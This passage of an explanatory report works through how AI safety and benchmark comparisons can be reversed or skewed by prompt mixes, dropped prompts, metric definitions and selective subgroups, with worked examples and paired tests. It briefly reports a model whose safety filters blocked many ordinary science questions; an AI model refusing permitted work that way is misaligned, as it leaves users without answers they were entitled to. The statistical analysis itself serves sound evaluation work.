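A reversal can require a strong subgroup variable, as the invented comparison at the start of the report shows. The rival's unsafe rate was 1.87 times the new model's overall but 0.8 times the new model's in each language group. Dividing 1.87 by 0.8 gives 2.33, the ratio that language had to account for. Other languages were four times as common in the rival's test and made failure five times as likely, which allows a ratio of at most 2.5, only slightly more than the reversal needed.

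Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, show that with a two-valued property, a reversal also requires the four subgroup rates to fall in a fixed order, from lowest to highest: B on easy prompts, A on easy prompts, B on hard prompts, A on hard prompts. In the invented comparison, these rates were 4%, 5%, 20% and 25%. Whenever the rates are in this order, some pair of mixes produces a reversal.

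Real variables are sometimes strong enough to reverse a comparison. In the kidney-stone data, open surgery failed 1.26 times as often as keyhole surgery overall, which gives an E-value of only 1.8. Large stones were 3.3 times as common among the open cases, and their failure rate was 2.3 times that of small stones with keyhole surgery and 3.9 times with open surgery. Age also reversed a comparison early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

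### How often reversals occur

The calculation by Pavlides and Perlman gives one estimate of how often all these requirements are met by chance. For a safety comparison, each of their random tables would consist of eight shares that add up to 1, one for each combination of model, subgroup and outcome. Hadjicostas proved that if all such tables are equally likely, exactly one in 60 (about 1.67%) contains a full reversal, according to *Association and Simpson conversion in 2×2×2 contingency tables* (2018). Under another standard assumption, which makes lopsided tables more likely, the figure is 2.67%. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan favour a distribution that makes lopsided tables even more likely, and got 4.29% from ten million random tables.

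These percentages are not the chance of a reversal in an actual safety test, because they come from random tables in which models fail half the time on average and the two models' prompt mixes vary freely. The chance falls to zero if testers give both models the same mix, and rises if they take one model's prompts from a much harder source.

Hadjicostas (1998), in *The Asymptotic Proportion of Subdivisions of a 2×2 Table*, came closer to the developer's question by keeping the overall counts fixed and considering every way of dividing the four numbers (safe and unsafe responses for each model) between two subgroups. In large tables, at most one division in 12 produces a reversal, even when ties within a subgroup are allowed. This proportion covers all numerically possible divisions, most of which won't correspond to any kind of prompt that a developer could name.

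The automated search by Yang and colleagues, which looked for reversals within smaller populations as well as in whole datasets, worked with recorded attributes instead. It covered four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Reversals | After merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 8 | 3,880 | 3,460 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | 6,878 | 4,931 |
| Loan applications | about 3 million | 12 | 18,330 | 16,293 |
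| Diabetes indicators | 253,681 | 35 | 1,464,250 | 1,065,189 |

The number of reversals correlates much more closely with the number of attributes than with the number of records. The diabetes data contain nearly six reversals per person, while the far larger loan data contain fewer than one per hundred applications. In Yang and colleagues' artificial datasets, the number of reversals grew exponentially with the number of attributes.

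Including a similar search of another dataset, Downey tried almost 100,000 combinations and found about 100 reversals. In many of them, the overall trend was almost flat. For example, people with less confidence in the press were very slightly less likely to accept premarital sex overall, but very slightly more likely to accept it within each political group. This fits Cornfield's conditions, since a weak property is enough to reverse a ratio close to 1. The same applies to two models with unsafe rates of 9% and 10%, where the E-value is about 1.5.

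### Combining attributes until something reverses

A developer with no single attribute strong enough to cause a reversal might try combining many weak ones. The usual objection is that this makes the subgroups smaller, the estimates noisier and the description contrived. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how many attributes the developer has for each prompt in the test.

Crossing all the attributes doesn't help the developer much. In a test with 1,000 prompts per model, eight yes-or-no attributes create 256 subgroups with only about four prompts per model in each. A full reversal requires A to have at least one failure in every subgroup, but if its unsafe rate is 10%, it has only 100 failures. Sorting the 256 combinations into two groups called "hard" and "easy" would be more effective.

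Suppose the testers drew both models' prompts at random from one pool, so that the two sets differ only by chance. The developer can still add up these small differences by labeling as hard every combination of attributes that happens to be more common among B's prompts. With three attributes, which give eight combinations of about equal size, the hard group's share of B's prompts would typically be about 5 points larger than its share of A's. That is too little to reverse a 10-point gap, even if every hard prompt produced a failure and no easy prompt did. With eight attributes, the difference in shares could reach about 29 points, and reversing the gap would require the unsafe rates in the hard and easy groups to differ by more than 35 points. With twelve attributes, there are 4,096 combinations for 2,000 prompts. About 60% of the prompts would be the only one with their combination, and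 the developer could reverse the gap by sorting those individually, almost as freely as in the arbitrary splits of the previous section.

So a reversal can still appear in the data at hand when subgroups shrink, but it is unlikely to recur with a fresh set of prompts, which would have different chance imbalances. The perturbation tests by Yang and colleagues support this, since reversals in small populations were the least likely to survive random changes to the data.

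The reply is weaker when the two models' prompts come from different sources. Some attributes will then be much more common in one model's prompts because the sources differ, and a search may find a large, simple subgroup that reverses the gap and would do so again on new prompts from the same sources. Subgroups also don't shrink if the developer tries 50 properties one at a time and reports the one that reverses the gap.

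A developer can also give a contrived rule a simple name. For example, it could use a formula with a dozen conditions to label prompts "complex", and readers would see only two large subgroups with a plausible description. They could still check whether complex prompts were common enough in B's test, and led to failures often enough, to account for the gap. But they would need to see the formula to judge whether it describes a real kind of prompt.

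## Comparisons in which both models answer the same prompts

Testers can avoid different mixes of prompts by having both models answer the same prompts the same number of times. If a tenth of the prompts are long medical questions, those questions make up a tenth of each model's test. The same is true of every other property of a prompt, however many conditions it takes to describe. A developer then cannot create a full reversal by sorting the prompts, but it can still find subgroups in which its model leads and leave out prompts that hurt its model's results.

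### Why no split of the prompts gives a full reversal

A full reversal requires the models to have different mixes of prompts, by the weighted-average formula, and here the mix is the same for both. The gap between their overall rates is the average of the gaps within the subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the prompts. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if A is safer overall, it must lead in at least one subgroup by at least the overall gap.

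A developer can't produce a full reversal however they choose the subgroups, even if they read every response before sorting the prompts. The result also holds if each model answers each prompt five times, or if testers count some prompts more heavily than others, as long as they treat both models alike.

Partial reversals remain possible. Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, with these results:

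| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| A unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A's unsafe rate is 5% and B's is 8%. But most of the 20 prompts on which only A failed could be in English:

| | Model A | Model B | B's rate minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 25 of 600 (4.2%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | −1.2 points |
| Prompts in other languages | 25 of 400 (6.3%) | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | +9.3 points |
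| All prompts | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | +3 points |

The weighted average of the two gaps is −0.7 + 3.7 = 3 points, which must equal the overall gap. B's developer could truthfully advertise B as the safer model in English. One prompt on which only A failed is enough for a partial reversal, since that prompt could be a subgroup by itself. Such a subgroup exists unless B also failed on every prompt that A failed on.

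### How many prompts a developer would have to drop

B's developer could also drop some prompts from the test, perhaps calling them ambiguous. If it drops 31 of the 50 prompts on which only B failed, the remaining 969 prompts include all 50 of A's failures but only 49 of B's. B then has the lower unsafe rate, 5.06% versus 5.16%.

The developer must drop at least 31 prompts to reverse the comparison. B starts with 30 more failures than A. Dropping a prompt that only B failed reduces that difference by one, dropping one that only A failed increases it, and dropping one that both or neither failed leaves it unchanged. Dropping 30 prompts can therefore at most make the failure counts equal, and the developer has to drop one more for B to have fewer failures than A.

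If B has d more failures than A, B's developer must drop at least d + 1 prompts to reverse the comparison. Dropping d + 1 is enough if A failed alone at least once, because the prompts that only B failed outnumber those that only A failed by exactly d, so there are at least d + 1 of them to drop. The developer must therefore drop a larger share of the test than the gap between the two failure rates. A gap of half a percentage point on 1,000 prompts requires dropping six prompts, while a gap of 30 points requires dropping more than 30% of the test.

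Readers who know how many prompts the developer excluded can use this rule to check whether the exclusions could have reversed the result. Suppose B has 12 fewer failures than A after B's developer excluded ten prompts. Even if B failed on all ten and A failed on none, B would still have two fewer failures on the full test. If the developer had excluded 40 prompts, A could have had fewer failures on the full test.

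The rule assumes one attempt per prompt. With five attempts per prompt, dropping one prompt can remove five of B's failures, so dropping as few as seven could reverse an excess of 30. The rule also assumes that the developer knows which prompts to drop. Dropping 31 of the 1,000 prompts at random would reduce B's excess by about one failure on average.

### The paired test

Using the same prompts also makes it easier to tell a real gap from chance. The usual standard error formula is for rates from separate samples. For rates of 5% and 8% on 1,000 prompts, it gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors. But some prompts are hard for both models, so their failures overlap and the formula overstates the standard error.

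In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a better method to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They adapt McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' results differ. If the models are equally safe on average, each is equally likely to have the worse result on any of those prompts.

In the example, the models disagree on 70 prompts, 50 of them to B's disadvantage and 20 to A's. A fair coin gives a result at least that uneven about once in 2,300 sets of 70 tosses. McNemar's own approximation is

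(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9,

where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Some researchers first subtract 1 from the difference, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which lowers the result slightly to 12.0.

The test can work with few prompts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method succeeds on eight where the old one fails, and fails on one where the old one succeeds. The test leaves out the other 11 tasks, on which both methods had the same result. The probability that nine fair coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as eight to one is 3.9%.

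Kübler and colleagues consider a model that is right about half the time and a compressed version that differs from it on a tenth of the questions. They say that treating the two results as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their experiments, compression lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by only 0.79 points, but the paired test gave a probability of about one in 59,000 that chance alone would produce a drop that large.

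Prompts on which the models agree still affect the size of the gap. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to produce a disagreement when the aim is only to detect a decline, because they cost money and don't help detect it. If testers kept only the 70 disagreements in the example, A's unsafe rate would be 29% and B's 71%. The gap would grow from 3 points to 43 without any new evidence that A is safer.

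The paired test also helps with partial reversals. In the example, the models disagree on 23 English prompts, with A doing worse on 15 and B on 8. Flipping a fair coin 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time, so B's lead in English could easily be luck. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model's answers can change with the hardware, or with the other requests processed at the same time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Two runs of the same model would therefore usually disagree on some prompts, and each run would look safer on some of them.

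But the test does not protect against a developer who chooses prompts after seeing the responses. After the 31 exclusions, 20 of the remaining disagreements go against A and 19 against B, which is no evidence that either model is safer. If the developer drops 42 prompts instead of 31, B has 38 failures to A's 50, and the disagreements split 20 to 8 in B's favour. That difference is significant at the 5% level, although the test on all the prompts strongly favoured A.

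### What breaks the guarantee

Many apparent same-prompt comparisons don't quite meet the definition. Some of these differences are harmless, but others make a full reversal possible again.

**Adaptive attacks.** In a multi-turn attack, the attacker chooses each message based on the model's previous reply, so two models that start with the same 1,000 requests may then receive quite different messages. Suppose the attacker switches to role-play whenever a model hesitates and to a claim of authority whenever it refuses outright. If one model hesitates in 80% of conversations and the other in 20%, they face very different mixes of tactics, and splitting the results by tactic could fully reverse the comparison. Splitting them by opening request still couldn't fully reverse it, provided that each request has the same weight for both models.

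If testers try difficult prompts more often on one model and then pool all the responses, difficult prompts make up a larger share of that model's total. Testers can fix this by calculating each model's unsafe rate on each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Averaging doesn't help if a prompt counts as a failure whenever any attempt produces an unsafe response, because the model given more attempts has more chances to fail, as in the published comparison of 392 attempts with one.

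Even when both models make the same number of attempts, their order can depend on how testers count unsafe responses. Suppose each model answers every prompt three times. A gives one unsafe response to each of 30 prompts, and B gives three to each of 12. B has fewer prompts with any unsafe response (12 against 30), but A has fewer unsafe responses in total (30 against 36). *VIALS-AA* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows how consistency can affect comparisons in practice. The firm gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once differed in how often they solved them all three times. The headline score counts only questions answered correctly every time, and the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 103.

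**Excluded errors.** A response may be missing because a server timed out or a filter blocked the request. If testers drop that prompt for one model and keep it for the other, the mixes differ. Suppose a test has 500 short prompts and 500 long ones, and A's server times out on 200 of the long ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10 of 500 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Long prompts | 90 of 300 (30%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
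| All scored prompts | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) |

The comparison fully reverses even though the testers sent both models the same prompts. Removing the 200 prompts from B's results too would restore the guarantee for the remaining 800, but those 800 may not be typical of the original test.

Testers also have to decide whether to treat a refusal as an error, count it as a failure or send the question to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this choice affected the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safety filters blocked many science questions. The testing company Vals AI first let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked questions. With that help, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The same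 change lowered the overall score across all of the company's tests only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

**Different versions of a test.** Developers sometimes compare a new model's score with an older score that a rival published, but the test may have changed in between. When Artificial Analysis updated its long-document test in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), it corrected the answers to two questions, changed the grading program, and warned that old and new scores were "not directly comparable". Larger revisions replace whole groups of questions, so the models no longer answer the same prompts.

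**Overlapping categories.** The guarantee applies only if each prompt belongs to one subgroup, but a prompt can count as both "hate speech" and "politics". In the example of 1,000 prompts, B's developer could make three categories that each contain all 20 prompts on which only A failed, and split the 50 on which only B failed into groups of 17, 17 and 16. B would then have fewer failures in every category, and together the categories could cover the whole test. This requires the prompts on which only A failed to carry many labels, more than 2.5 each on average in this example, so a reader can detect the overlap by checking whether the category sizes add up to more than the number of prompts.

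### Subgroups defined by the responses

Response-defined subgroups allow a full reversal only if the two models end up with different prompts in them.

Suppose a critic looks only at the 50 prompts on which A failed. A's unsafe rate there is 100%, and B's is 60%, because B failed on 30 of them. On the 80 prompts on which B failed, B's rate is 100% and A's is 37.5%. Each developer could call the other model's failures "the hardest prompts" and report a large lead on them. These subgroups are lopsided, but both models answer the same prompts and A has the lower unsafe rate overall, so any split of the full set must contain at least one subgroup where A leads. If the 50 prompts that A failed form one subgroup, A leads on the other 950, where it had no failures and B had 50.

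The same bias can enter a test before anyone reports a result. If testers collect prompts that one model failed on and then try them on another model, the first model starts at a disadvantage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also used models' answers to make sure that its questions were difficult enough, but the models came from many developers, which should make the selection less unfair to any one of them.

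A full reversal becomes possible again when each model's responses define its own subgroup. Suppose someone divides the 1,000 responses from each model according to whether the response opens with a refusal. (Some responses open with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Doesn't open with a refusal | 34 of 200 (17%) | 76 of 600 (12.7%) |
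| All responses | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

B is now safer in both subgroups, even though both models answered the same prompts. A is safer overall, mainly because it refuses twice as often and responses that open with a refusal are much less likely to be unsafe. Comparing only the rates within the subgroups would miss this, because A's additional refusals affect the sizes of the subgroups and not those rates.

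Often a report gives only one of the response-defined subgroups. Suppose two models answer the same 100 factual questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 28 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 42 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 28% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 40% |

A gives fewer wrong answers than B. But A guesses on 60% of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, while B guesses on only 40% of the 70 it doesn't get right. This is not strictly a full reversal, because neither model can be wrong on the questions it got right, so they tie at 0% there. It still has the same effect on a reader who sees only the last row.

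### The AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test of factual knowledge, reports a figure of this kind. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and a grading model then marks the response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

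incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The formula doesn't include correct answers. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of all questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly.

The current version, from October 2026, has different questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. On this version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The figures for the other models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm published some of the numbers directly, and the rest, including all the shares of wrong answers, follow from them approximately by arithmetic:

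| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | "Hallucination rate" | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 but has the higher hallucination rate, like model A in the invented example. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain this reversal. A developer could put either model ahead by choosing which number to report.

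Some of the answers behind the Fable 5.2 figure may come from a different model, because the firm tests Fable with a fallback that passes requests to another Anthropic model when a safety filter flags them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

The choice of measure matters less for the Gemini models, since both have far fewer wrong answers and lower hallucination rates than the Claude models. Martindale (2026) called Carbon the "least likely to hallucinate" in a headline for *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, although Argon did better than Carbon on both measures at the settings in the table. The same wording would be more misleading in a comparison of the two Claude models, because the model with the lower hallucination rate is more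 likely to answer a question from the test incorrectly.

The rate alone is also a poor guide to how many wrong answers a user will see. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's. At that rate, a model that gets 66 of 100 questions right gives about 20 wrong answers, while one that gets 80 right gives about 12.

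There are good reasons to report the hallucination rate anyway. Jackson and colleagues argue that a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right, while saying "I don't know" is never counted as correct. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions has a different weakness, because a model can do well just by knowing more. The hallucination rate comes closer to measuring what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. That is useful to someone who wants the model to look up answers it doesn't know, or who plans to ask it about an obscure subject.

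In the invented example, suppose the next 100 questions are harder, and A gets only 20 right and B only 10. If A still answers wrongly on 60% of the questions it doesn't get right, and B on 40%, A will give 48 wrong answers and B 36. B, the worse choice on the easier test, is now the better one. The hallucination rate would have predicted this only if it stayed the same as the questions got harder. Jackson and colleagues caution that their groupings of models by reliability may not carry over to questions of a different difficulty.

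The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 20 of the 42 questions it used to decline. It now gets 50 right and 28 wrong, and declines 22. It gives no more wrong answers than before, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 56% because the denominator no longer includes the questions it learned to answer.

A real update shows a milder version of this effect. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the older questions. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate had risen nine points, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model did give more wrong answers, but they rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the net score stayed level.

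A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates (8%). In September, Artificial Analysis' entry for MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model, had the lowest (1%). The net score only partly corrects for this, since a model that never answers gets zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, although no model came close to declining every question. Zero would now be far behind the leaders, which answer many more questions correctly than incorrectly.

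### Harm scores that leave out refusals

A safety test can create the same problem by scoring only the responses that aren't refusals. Suppose two models receive the same 100 harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 40 |
| Answered without giving harmful help | 2 | 36 |
| Gave harmful help | 8 | 24 |
| Harmful share of all requests | 8% | 24% |
| Harmful share of requests not refused | 80% | 40% |

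A gave harmful help a third as often as B, but it looks twice as dangerous if the score leaves out refusals.

The second measure can still be useful because an attacker may find a way to stop a model refusing, and the harm would then depend on what the model can do when it answers. If a new attack removed all refusals, and the new answers were as harmful as the existing ones, A would give harmful help with 80 of the 100 requests and B with 40. This would help a developer decide how far to rely on refusals. The measure would also distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong. An overall unsafe rate might treat the two alike.

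The new answers may not resemble the old ones, however, as the forecast assumes. A answered only ten requests, perhaps because those ten were unusual in a way its training had missed. Its 80% is an estimate from those ten, while B's 40% comes from 60 requests, many of which A refused. A fairer test of what the models can do would stop both from refusing and give them all 100 requests again, so that both answer the same prompts.

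Leaving out refusals also gives a developer an easy way to improve its model's score. Suppose A's developer trains it to give vague, harmless replies to 80 of the 90 requests it now refuses. The model still gives harmful help eight times, but it now answers 90 requests instead of ten. Its score therefore falls from 80% to 9%.

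## Choosing which subgroups to show and how much each counts

Giving both models the same prompts rules out a full reversal. The developer of the less safe model can still change the headline result by choosing how much each subgroup counts, which subgroups to publish, and what instructions to give the judge.

### How far the mix can move a result

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts about fraud, weapons and privacy. B's unsafe rate is 4 points higher than A's for fraud and 1 point higher for weapons, but 3 points lower for privacy. If a positive gap favours A, the three gaps are +4, +1 and −3, and the overall gap depends on the mix:

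| Fraud | Weapons | Privacy | Overall gap | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | +0.7 | A |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.8 | B |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | +3.0 | A |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | −1.9 | B |

As with the kidney stones, the overall gap always lies between the smallest and largest subgroup gaps, and changing the mix can produce any value in that range. A new mix can therefore change which model is ahead only if each model is ahead in at least one subgroup. For example, if the test has only fraud and privacy prompts, and fraud makes up a share t of them, the overall gap is 4t − 3(1 − t), which rises steadily from −3 to +4 as t goes from 0 to 1.

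A small change of mix can be enough to reverse a comparison. Fraud and privacy differ by 7 points, so moving 1% of the mix from fraud to privacy lowers the overall gap by 0.07 points. Starting from equal shares, a shift of about 9.5% of the mix produces a tie. In general, the smallest shift that does so is

overall gap / (largest subgroup gap − smallest subgroup gap),

provided that the subgroup losing weight has that much to lose. Comparisons with a small overall gap and large differences between subgroups are the easiest to reverse.

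*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test based on government and company policies on AI, reports enough detail to try this with real models. Its judge gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a higher score is safer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both average 0.60. But Gemini leads by 0.56 to 0.00 on advice in heavily regulated industries, and Qwen leads by 0.75 to 0.46 on high-risk financial activities. The overall result could range from a Gemini lead of 0.56 to a Qwen lead of 0.29, depending on the mix of categories.

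The test's own weighting of categories is also a choice. The evaluation used eight prompts for each of 335 specific risks, so categories divided into more risks count for more. If every category counted equally, Qwen would lead Gemini by about 0.02.

The mix of languages can also change which model scores higher. Qwen3-235B beats Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by 0.67 to 0.64 in English, but trails it by 0.60 to 0.64 across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, each of which has a quarter of the prompts. Qwen's score outside English is therefore about 0.58. Qwen would lead overall if English made up more than roughly two-thirds of the test, though rounding in the published scores makes the exact threshold uncertain.

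For other pairs of models, a developer cannot reverse the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores at least as high as xAI's Grok 4.3 in every category, so no choice of categories or weights could put Grok ahead.

### Evidence from tests of knowledge and reasoning

The most detailed evidence on mixes comes from tests of what models know, where answers are easier to mark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and other properties. It built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, in the proportions of MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena, the last two being well-known tests. It repeated this 100 times with 15 open models (ones whose weights anyone can download). On average, a model's score varied across the four mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean.

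Those are changes in each model's own score. The gap between two models changes only if the new mix helps one more than the other, which happened fairly often. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) switched order between science questions and questions on art and sports. A mix designed for a legal chatbot changed the top model from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B.

Comparisons between models with similar overall scores were the easiest to reverse. Among pairs whose overall English scores were within five points, the median gap was 1.24 points. But in a typical pair, the models' scores on individual subjects differed by an average of 4.7 points. By the formula above, a modest change in the mix of subjects could reverse many of these comparisons, provided neither model leads on every subject.

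Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a single number, "harmony", for how well an overall score represents its parts. Their method sorts the questions into k subgroups on which a model makes similar predictions. If subgroup i has share wᵢ and accuracy aᵢ, and the overall accuracy is μ, the subgroup gets a weight pᵢ in proportion to

wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²).

Here b sets how quickly the weight falls as a subgroup's accuracy moves away from the overall figure. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, harmony is

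−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

This equals 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one subgroup has nearly all the weight. A low value can mean that the model's accuracy is uneven, that a few subgroups dominate the test, or both.

Uzunoğlu and his colleagues calculated harmony for 19 benchmarks and 36 models, then removed very similar questions to make the benchmarks more even. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high harmony, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with low harmony. This difference arose partly because they removed more questions from the benchmarks with lower harmony. Harmony also describes only one model at a time. Two models that do badly on the same subgroups can each have low harmony, even if the gap between them hardly depends on the mix of subgroups.

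### Leaving subgroups out

Leaving a subgroup out gives it a weight of zero. If B's developer drops the fraud prompts from the first example and weights the other two subgroups equally, the overall gap goes from +0.7 to −1. This reversal relies on real differences between the models, but a developer who can look at many subgroups doesn't need real differences to reverse the comparison.

Suppose two models are equally safe and a developer compares them in 20 subgroups, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. In each subgroup, luck has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant lead for the developer's model and a 2.5% chance of producing one for its rival. The chance that the developer's model gets no significant lead in any subgroup is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one to advertise:

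| Subgroups examined | Chance of at least one significant lead for the developer's model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 92% |

These figures assume that the subgroups are independent, which is roughly true when each prompt belongs to only one. Categories that share prompts tend to be lucky together, so each extra one adds less. (Statistical corrections for multiple tests can remove this advantage, but only if someone knows how many subgroups the developer examined.)

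A significant lead that arose by chance would also look large. With unsafe rates of around 10% and each model tested on its own set of 50 prompts per subgroup, the standard error of the gap is 6 points, so a lead has to reach about 12 points to be significant. Even if the developer's model were really 3 points worse in every subgroup, it would have about a 13% chance of showing a significant lead in at least one of the 20 subgroups.

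A famous demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial in which about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks received either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results, and combined them. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths:

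| Star sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. For Capricorns, it seemed to halve the death rate.

Such a result was quite likely. If the signs are equally common, each has about 1,430 patients, and aspirin's true advantage of about 2.5 percentage points is 1.5 standard errors. Aspirin would then do worse than the placebo in any given sign about 6.6% of the time, and in at least one of the 12 about 56% of the time. So even when one model is safer in every subgroup, the rival's developer has a reasonable chance of finding one where its own model looks safer by luck.

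A subgroup analysis by sex, which is more plausible than one by star sign, did affect treatment. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode resembling a stroke. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, and a subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin didn't help them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and didn't include women until 1998.

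Peto thinks the overall result is often the best guide to what a treatment does in each subgroup. This applies only partly to AI models, because two models from different companies can be trained very differently on, for example, medical advice. A difference of 0.56 between them in one category may well be real, and testing both on new prompts of the same kind would usually show whether it is.

### Choosing datasets in forecasting research

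Researchers who invent forecasting methods make a similar choice when they decide which public datasets to test on. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this choice could matter. They ran 13 methods on common datasets, such as records of tourism and road traffic. (The paper's text gives 13 datasets, but its table lists 14.) For each method, they looked for the selection of datasets that made it rank highest.

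Most papers use about four datasets. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could make any one of six methods out of 13 (46%) look like the best, and put any one of ten (77%) in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%, and with six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but it could come first on a well-chosen set of six.

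These percentages are high partly because there are 715 ways to pick four datasets from 13, and a method needs to come out best in only one of those selections. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six lowered the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%. Testing on four of 13 datasets also leaves out more than two-thirds of the evidence, which would be an extreme omission in a safety report on a public benchmark. The omission would be harder to notice if the developer had run many separate tests and no outsider had a list of them.

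An earlier demonstration shows how convincing such a selection can look. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a short imaginary paper about a "new method" for classifying data recorded over time, which was a standard method applied after deleting the first quarter of each recording. The results table gave real figures for 20 datasets, and the new method beat the standard one on all of them, in one case cutting the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

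The full archive had 85 datasets. If a win requires an improvement of at least one percentage point, the new method won on 19 of them and lost or drew on the other 66. Its largest improvement was 6.8 points, but on one set of medical images it did 23 points worse. The imaginary paper had shown all 19 wins, plus one improvement of less than one point.

Dau and colleagues also quote published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining why. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, and there can be good reasons for using only some of the data. One group, for example, said it had picked 17 small datasets because its method was slow. Without such an explanation, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

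### Choosing the prompts and the judge in safety tests

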